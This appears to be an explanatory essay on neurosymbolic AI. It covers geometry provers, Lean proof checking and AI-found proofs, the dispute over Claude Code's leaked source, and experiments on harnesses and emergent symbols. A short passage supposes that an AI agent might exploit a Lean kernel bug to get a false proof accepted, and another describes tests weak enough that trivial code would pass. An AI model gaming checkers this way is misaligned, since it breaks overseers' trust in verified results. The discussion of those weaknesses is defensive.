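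The thirty problems are too few to separate good systems, and most of them are fairly easy for an Olympiad, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems that people had rated for difficulty. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, the random-point method 204 and HAGeo 263. AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage because it kept only 16 partial constructions per round instead of 512 so that it could finish in time on one machine. HAGeo and the random-point method can be compared more fairly because they used the same engine and the same number of attempts, and HAGeo's heuristics let it solve 59 more problems. On the 65 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry solved 2 and HAGeo 6.

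Trinh and colleagues also underestimated an older symbolic method. In the 1970s, the mathematician Wen-Tsun Wu showed how to turn a geometry theorem into polynomial equations that a program can test. The result is reliable but gives no proof that a person would want to read. Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Duan and colleagues cite later work in which it solved 15 alone and 27 together with AlphaGeometry.

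### AlphaGeometry2

The set of 30 problems left out every problem that AlphaGeometry's language could not express. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the original language covered 66% of all geometry problems set at the IMO between 2000 and 2024. They raised this to 88% by adding, for example, points that move along a line and sums of several angles. The remaining 12% involve inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points.

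AlphaGeometry2 also has a faster engine. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve alone, the average time it took to derive everything it could fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. The new engine can also handle one point that has two names. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. The language model can propose a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X′ is the same point as X, because a and b meet at only one point, so X is on the circle. The original engine could not do this because it treated points with different names as different points.

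AlphaGeometry2 replaces the original language model with a version of Google's Gemini trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. It runs several searches at the same time, which share the facts they prove. It solved 42 of 50 problems (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for the original AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi and colleagues estimate that an average IMO gold medallist would solve 40.9. Six of the eight problems AlphaGeometry2 missed could not be expressed in its formal language.

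The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the other 26 successes needed extra points added to the diagram. When the model gave only its most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of those 26. With 32 suggestions it solved 9, and the rest required the full search. The system therefore relied on the engine to test a very large number of suggestions, most of which did not lead to a proof.

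On the older set of 30 problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved all of them and HAGeo solved 28. Duan and colleagues did not run HAGeo on the wider set of 50, so it is unclear how much the better language model gains over good heuristics there.

A person or a language model still has to translate each problem into AlphaGeometry's language. In that language, the goal of the isosceles example is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express, and people translated the rest.

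Trinh and colleagues hoped that other branches of mathematics could use the same method, which needs a fast symbolic engine and a way to generate random theorems. In their review *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) conclude that such systems are closely tailored to one subject and may not transfer to others without substantial changes. Plane geometry is unusual because it has an engine that can derive nearly everything of interest from a diagram in seconds. For the rest of mathematics, researchers have mostly turned to a general proof assistant.

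### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which contains a large part of ordinary mathematics. A proof in Lean is a piece of data, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks it.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a Lean proof, showing that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the theorem is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's kernel checks that the function accepts any proof of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". It checks long proofs in the same way, down to the definitions and a few axioms.

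People usually build these functions with tactics rather than writing them directly. Tactics are small programs that construct the proof step by step, such as one that solves linear inequalities. A tactic may contain a bug, and a language model may choose a useless one, but the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if a step does not follow. AlphaGeometry's engine had no such check on its deductions.

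A proof can also leave a gap, marked in Lean with the word `sorry`, or assume an extra axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, so any other entry on the list is a warning sign.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. If somebody translating it into Lean added the condition z < x by mistake, the theorem would become easy, because z<sup>n</sup> would be smaller than x<sup>n</sup> and so could not equal x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup>. Lean would accept a correct proof of a few lines, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's theorem.

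A translation can also turn a true theorem into a false one. The equation might appear as z<sup>n</sup> − x<sup>n</sup> − y<sup>n</sup> = 0, which looks equivalent but isn't in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero and it defines 3 − 5 as 0. With x = y = z = 1, the left side is 1 − 1 − 1, which Lean evaluates to 0, so the equation has a solution and the translated theorem is false.

Logic-LM and Amazon's policy checker face the same translation problem, but it is easier to manage in mathematics. Each new refund policy or customer message needs its own translation, while the statement of a famous theorem is short, and many mathematicians can examine it once, along with the definitions it uses. If Lean then accepts the proof, nobody has to read it to know that it is correct, however long it is.

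Checking proofs with Lean relies on Lean itself working properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by a security company, shows a tiny false proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The bug affected all stable versions up to that one, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0. Bugs like this are a greater concern when AI agents write the proofs, because an agent might exploit one. One defence is to check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel, because a false proof would then have to get past both.

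### From a silver medal to perfect scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert et al.) searches for proofs inside Lean. A neural network reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses this estimate to decide which branch to explore, much as A* uses h(n), although nothing guarantees that the estimate is never too high.

AlphaProof learned mainly by trial and error. A language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from the successful ones. Many of the translations did not match the original problems, but this did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. Mistranslation would matter a great deal if the goal were to solve the original problem.

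At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement. On non-geometry problems from earlier IMOs, AlphaProof solved at best 75.7% of those in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics.

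People translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions" with a certain property. For these, Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, far longer than contestants have, and during that time it trained on variations of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions.

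A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did better without Lean. Each wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 points, enough for gold. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points in July 2026. *Pour la première fois, des IA obtiennent 100% au plus prestigieux concours* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reports perfect scores for two Chinese companies.

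*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, also reached gold standard at the 2025 IMO. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved in Lean all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates.

Lean is therefore no longer needed to solve Olympiad problems. These problems have known solutions, and an expert can mark a proof of a page or two. A proof checker is more valuable in research, where nobody knows the answer in advance and the proof may be too long for anyone to read.

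### Machine-checked research

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* also describes early research results. Aristotle and AxiomProver each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some projects still needed people. For example, two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise an existing result, the Brascamp–Lieb theorem.

The results became much more significant in the second half of 2026. In August, Claude improved a long-standing result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2% and produced a formal proof. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

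In September, a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following the argument Andrew Wiles used to prove it in the 1990s. The Lean version is 13 million lines long, and Anthropic reports that the work took a little under two weeks. A comparison program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, which rules out errors like the extra condition z < x.

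OpenAI released a large collection of new results in October. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they came from an unreleased model that used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result on average. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

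Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any claimed proof in Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records one mathematician's check of the proof, and the check covers all four questions.

People could soon ask the same questions about a second proof, Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic released on 2 December. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a linear way, as a rotation or a stretch does. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, the axis of a rotation in three-dimensional space is invariant because the rotation leaves its points in place. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant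 subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check. The exact statement of the theorem was especially important because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. If the Lean theorem had been stated for Banach spaces, the proof would have been correct but the result would not have been new.

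| Buzzard's question | Riemann hypothesis (Rubinstein) | Invariant subspace problem (Go Check Yourself) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes, with an explanation of what each of the five theorems means | Yes, after tracing every definition; the theorem is about Hilbert spaces |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, all 175,187 files | Yes, in a separate installation |
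| Does it prove the stated theorem? | Yes, using only the three standard axioms | Yes, using only the three standard axioms |
| Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own kernel and one independent kernel accepted it | Three different kernels accepted it |

Programs answered three of the four questions. People still had to judge whether the formal statement had the intended meaning, though Rubinstein used Claude Code to help run the checks.

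The Lean community ran its own checks on the Riemann proof within a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's announcement of "full confidence" in the result. Ordinary referees could not have checked a proof of this length so quickly. Torres reports that on the day of that announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

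The Riemann proof has been checked, but it is still not understandable. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. Ju and Dong argue that a proof's real value lies in the insights and tools it gives other mathematicians. By that standard, much of the work on the Riemann proof remains.

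A proof checker also cannot determine a theorem's practical consequences. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new approach to problems in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, a new Cryptography Incident Review Group had already discussed the results that month at an invitation-only meeting at MIT. Lean can confirm that a theorem about such codes follows from Lean's axioms, but people have to work out whether the theorem endangers systems in use.

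## Claude Code and the dispute over what counts as neurosymbolic

For most software, programmers have no checker as strict as Lean, but they do have compilers, type checkers and tests, which language models can use too. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, set off an argument about whether the AI industry had quietly adopted neurosymbolic methods.

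### How a coding agent fixes a bug

The ordinary software around a model is called its harness, or scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes harnesses such as OpenCode and SWE-agent as letting the model choose each action, then carrying it out and returning the result.

Suppose a shop gives refunds on unopened items up to and including day 30, and its program contains this function:

```
def refund_due(days, opened):
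    return days < 30 and not opened
```

A test for day 30 fails. An agent might fix the bug like this:

| Step | The model's action | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Day 30: expected True, got False |
| 2 | Read the file | The two lines above |
| 3 | Replace `days < 30` with `day <= 30` | File edited; the name `day` is undefined |
| 4 | Replace `day <= 30` with `days <= 30` | File edited; no problems found |
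| 5 | Run the tests again | All tests pass |
| 6 | Report that the bug is fixed | Nothing, and the loop ends |

The harness catches the typing mistake in step 3 because it runs a quick check after every edit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this for Python files. It also blocks edits to files the model has not read, and sends a reminder if the model keeps making the same call. When an action fails, the model receives the error as text and can try something else.

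The harness knows nothing about refunds. The model worked out that `<` should be `<=`, and ordinary software showed whether the change worked.

Tests are a much weaker check than Lean's kernel because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If day 30 were the only case tested, a function that ignored the time limit would pass. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found gaps like this when they audited a benchmark of 731 programming tasks, including one task where a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

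### Marcus's argument from the leaked code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update had included a file meant for internal debugging.

In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak vindicated the neurosymbolic approach. His evidence was a file called print.ts, which has 3,167 lines of code and 486 branch points, places where the program chooses between paths, as in an "if" statement. He called this file the kernel of Claude Code and compared it to classical symbolic AI. He argued that Anthropic wrote it because language models are too erratic when a pattern has to be matched exactly. He concluded that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling, and that investors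 should take note.

Marcus traces this view to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, which argued that the mind manipulates symbols and that the neural networks popular at the time could not fully explain how. In a 2019 debate with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Marcus defended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. Bengio hoped to achieve the same kind of reasoning by extending deep learning.

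In Claude Code, a symbolic program surrounds the neural network, as Marcus recommended. But the network determines what is wrong with the code and how to fix it, which is the kind of reasoning that Bengio expected networks to learn.

### Plumbing and definitions

Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* treats the figures Marcus cites as evidence of bad engineering. The 3,167 lines are a single function. Besides running the agent, it handles keyboard interrupts, usage limits, Amazon cloud logins, plugin loading and model switching. A programmer quoted in the article thought it should be eight to ten separate modules. Marcus concedes in a footnote that the symbolic code is "a mess".

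It is also doubtful that print.ts is the kernel. *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) places the main loop in another file, query.ts. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* (0xlumos) also places it there, for both interactive and automated use.

Most large programs have hundreds of branches, so counting them reveals little about whether a program reasons. MYCIN drew conclusions about patients from if-then rules that stated medical knowledge, whereas a branch in print.ts may only decide what happens when a login expires. The leaked code does contain some pattern matching of the kind Marcus describes, such as a short list of swear words for detecting frustrated users. Defenders of the code say that such a list is faster and cheaper than asking the model, which would be true even if the model could do the job.

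If any ordinary code around a neural network made a system neurosymbolic, a chatbot would qualify just by having code that handles logins. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* calls the definition "blurry", and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". The field includes networks that guide a search, as in the Go program AlphaGo, and models that use a program to do a calculation. It also includes logic tensor networks, in which a statement can have a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1.

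In these examples, symbols or logic help solve the problem itself. The next table uses that definition, along with a looser and a stricter one.

| Definition | Chatbot with a login page | Claude Code | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code runs alongside a network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A symbolic program does part of the work of solving the problem | No | Yes, when it runs compilers, type checkers and tests | Yes |
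| A symbolic program reasons from explicit rules about the subject | No | Partly, since a type checker applies the rules of a programming language | Yes |

The middle definition is the most useful because it excludes login pages but still includes most of the systems that researchers call neurosymbolic. Claude Code meets this definition because of tools that programmers were using long before language models. The code in print.ts has little to do with whether it qualifies.

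### Changing the model and the harness separately

Marcus also claims that the symbolic part is why Claude Code is so good. Researchers can test this by running the same model in different harnesses and different models in the same harness.

The strongest evidence for Marcus comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton University hosts, the *Claude Code* page lists scores of 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 77.8% for the newer Opus 4.5 in that harness. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists only 42.2% for Opus 4.5 in a harness built for the benchmark and 33.3% in a general-purpose one. Replacing Claude Code with the benchmark's own harness therefore lowered Opus 4.5's score by 35.6 points, the same drop as going back to Opus 4.1 within Claude Code. The maintainers wrote on the *CORE-Bench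 Hard* page that Claude Code "drastically outperforms" their own harness, and they declared the benchmark solved after correcting some grading errors by hand.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models on several benchmarks. After allowing for cost, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In some cases, a different harness achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But most of their comparisons were with one general-purpose harness, which could exaggerate the benefit of switching if that harness was weak.

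Other experiments found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared harnesses by the length of the tasks that a model could complete in them. For Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with a simple loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how much they depended on chance, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of samples. Both commercial harnesses are designed for use with a person, so they may have been at a disadvantage in METR's tests, which had no person involved.

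The most careful comparison is Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated some runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The table shows the percentage of 445 programming tasks that each of four models solved, averaged where there were two runs.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
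|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 |

Within Claude Code, the best model beat the weakest by 25 points. Changing the harness never moved a model's score by more than about nine points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though they send the model the most and the least text at each step, respectively. On 45 harder tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running the same harness again.

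There were exceptions. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the harder tasks.

Other studies found that the harness mainly affects how many tokens an agent uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses using two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses. The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%.

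The large and small effects are compatible if a poor harness can hold a model back but a good one adds little beyond an adequate one. Liu and Han cite a study in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context of 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old results and intervened if the model got stuck, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 of 169. This gain from ordinary code comes mostly from managing the model's limited memory, and the code does no reasoning about the bug.

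None of these experiments removed the loop. Even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run its code and see the output, so the results don't show how well these models would write software without running it. The results are evidence against the idea that elaborate code like print.ts explains Claude Code's success.

### Tools, scaling and hand-built symbols

The argument over Claude Code combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that tools help language models, which hardly anyone disputes.

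Another claim is that scaling alone, meaning training larger networks on more data with more computing power, will fail. Belle and Marcus argue for this, and most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed in a 2025 survey, according to Scientific American. The success of systems that use tools doesn't establish the claim, because a system may use a tool for convenience or speed. Results without tools are more informative, and they increasingly count against the claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more planning tasks than the best classical planner, and general language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad without Lean.

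Those results don't show that scaling alone is enough either, because reasoning models also learn from rewards, which often depend on ordinary programs checking their answers. No leading system is a product of scaling alone, so the claim is hard to test.

The third claim is that people have to build the symbols in by hand. The leaked code is poor evidence for this claim because people may not have written most of it. Tech Trenches quotes Boris Cherny, the lead engineer, as saying in March 2026 that "Claude Code is 100% written by Claude Code".

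### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into programs by hand. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a program usually see an early gain, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program as computers get cheaper. In the 1970s, for instance, speech recognition programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

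Sutton names search and learning as two methods that benefit from more computing power. His essay is therefore not an argument for neural networks and against symbolic AI, though people often read it that way. His first example is Deep Blue, which relied on massive search and in which learning "did not play a big role". Scientific American wrongly writes that chess programs built on human strategies lost to programs "fed lots of game data". Deep Blue was a symbolic program, since it searched through explicit board positions using the rules of chess.

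The lesson therefore counts heavily against Cyc and the expert systems, whose builders wrote down knowledge one rule at a time, but not against A* or SAT solvers, which are general methods that can use whatever computing power is available. For the same reason, it is not an objection to a language model that calls a solver.

Sutton's argument counts more strongly against the elaborate parts of a harness. Fan and colleagues tested four models with and without a tool for keeping a written plan. The tool helped the weaker models solve more tasks, but for the stronger ones it mainly cut costs. Special tools for reading and editing files helped only the models that were poor at using a command line. As Sutton would predict, hand-built help mattered less as the general method improved.

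Sutton has not changed his position. In November 2025, Scientific American quoted him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to the manual crafting, so his objection would apply less to symbols that a network learned itself.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has been hostile to hybrids for longer. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus recalls that LeCun dismissed a 2018 essay defending them as "mostly wrong". Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. He doesn't believe in scaling language models either. Brown University (2026) reports an April talk in which he described them as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He wants networks to learn a world model from images, video and other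 data, and a program could then use that model to plan.

This resembles classical planning, except that the network learns the effects of actions instead of having them written in PDDL. LeCun now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). When he joined another company, Marcus wrote in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that the company "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one and called the move a complete reversal. LeCun's talk at Brown shows no such reversal. Planning with a learned model combines search with learning, which Sutton also favours in his essay.

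Some researchers are impatient with the dispute. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that people should use whatever works. Kaelbling's former student Jiayuan Mao used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. A network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and the hybrid needed a tenth as many. This saving is a good reason to build in symbols when data is scarce, as it often is in robotics.

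### Symbols that arise inside a network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found evidence that networks develop something like symbols during training, whereas both sides of the dispute tend to assume that symbols have to come from outside the network. The study uses mathematics that one of the researchers, Paul Smolensky, proposed in the late 1980s.

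A network represents a sentence as lists of numbers, called vectors. If it simply added up a number for each word, it would lose the order. With 3 for "cats" and 5 for "dogs", the nouns in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both add up to 8. Smolensky's solution is to multiply each word by a code for its role and then add the results. Let the code for the subject be [1, 0] and the code for the object be [0, 1]. Then "cats chase dogs" becomes

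3 × [1, 0] + 5 × [0, 1] = [3, 5],

and "dogs chase cats" becomes [5, 3]. In Smolensky's full scheme, words are vectors too, and a further transformation mixes the numbers together, so nobody can see the structure by looking at them.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether real networks use this structure. They proposed a set of roles, such as "adjective describing the subject", and trained a formula like Smolensky's to reproduce a network's internal vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's output and let the network finish its task.

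Their main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced its vectors for the whole problem at every layer, leaving only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. The model did almost as well as before, with its largest loss, 2.36 points, in arithmetic. Formulas with poorly chosen roles did worse, so the result depended on using the right structure.

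McCoy and colleagues also edited parts of the representation. In the example above, subtracting [3, 0] and adding [5, 0] changes the subject from cats to dogs. They gave GPT-OSS the sum −2 + 3 × −4 and edited the vectors to replace the 3 with an 8, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" to the economists, and the model responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They tried 31 kinds of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. These edits are the best evidence that the model uses the structure, because a formula could fit the vectors even if the model didn't use the structure it describes.

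The study is limited because the researchers chose the roles themselves, for narrow tasks whose structure they already understood, and ran the full analysis on only one language model. A good fit shows that the formula contains the information the model needs, but the formula may also contain information the model doesn't. The method also doesn't explain how the network builds these vectors. The structure should help a network handle familiar words in new positions, but other studies have found that networks do this poorly.

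McCoy and colleagues argue from their results that neural networks implement symbol systems approximately, a position between two older ones. Some cognitive scientists hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Others, including Marcus in a 1998 paper, hold that a network can do what a symbol system does only by implementing one. Part of McCoy and colleagues' evidence is that the edits usually worked but sometimes failed. They also trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's versions, which suggests that the model imperfectly implements a structure that the formula captures more cleanly.

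The failed edits are weaker evidence than the decoder, because some could have failed due to badly chosen roles. But if the main result holds for other models and broader tasks, it would partly support Newell and Simon, who thought that general intelligence requires symbols. It would also explain how a network can do symbolic work without anyone writing symbols into it, which is closer to what Bengio hoped for in 2019.

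It would not show that networks could have succeeded without symbols created by people. GPT-OSS learned from text, mathematics and code that people had written in symbolic form, and McCoy and colleagues note that the structure they found may depend on such training data.
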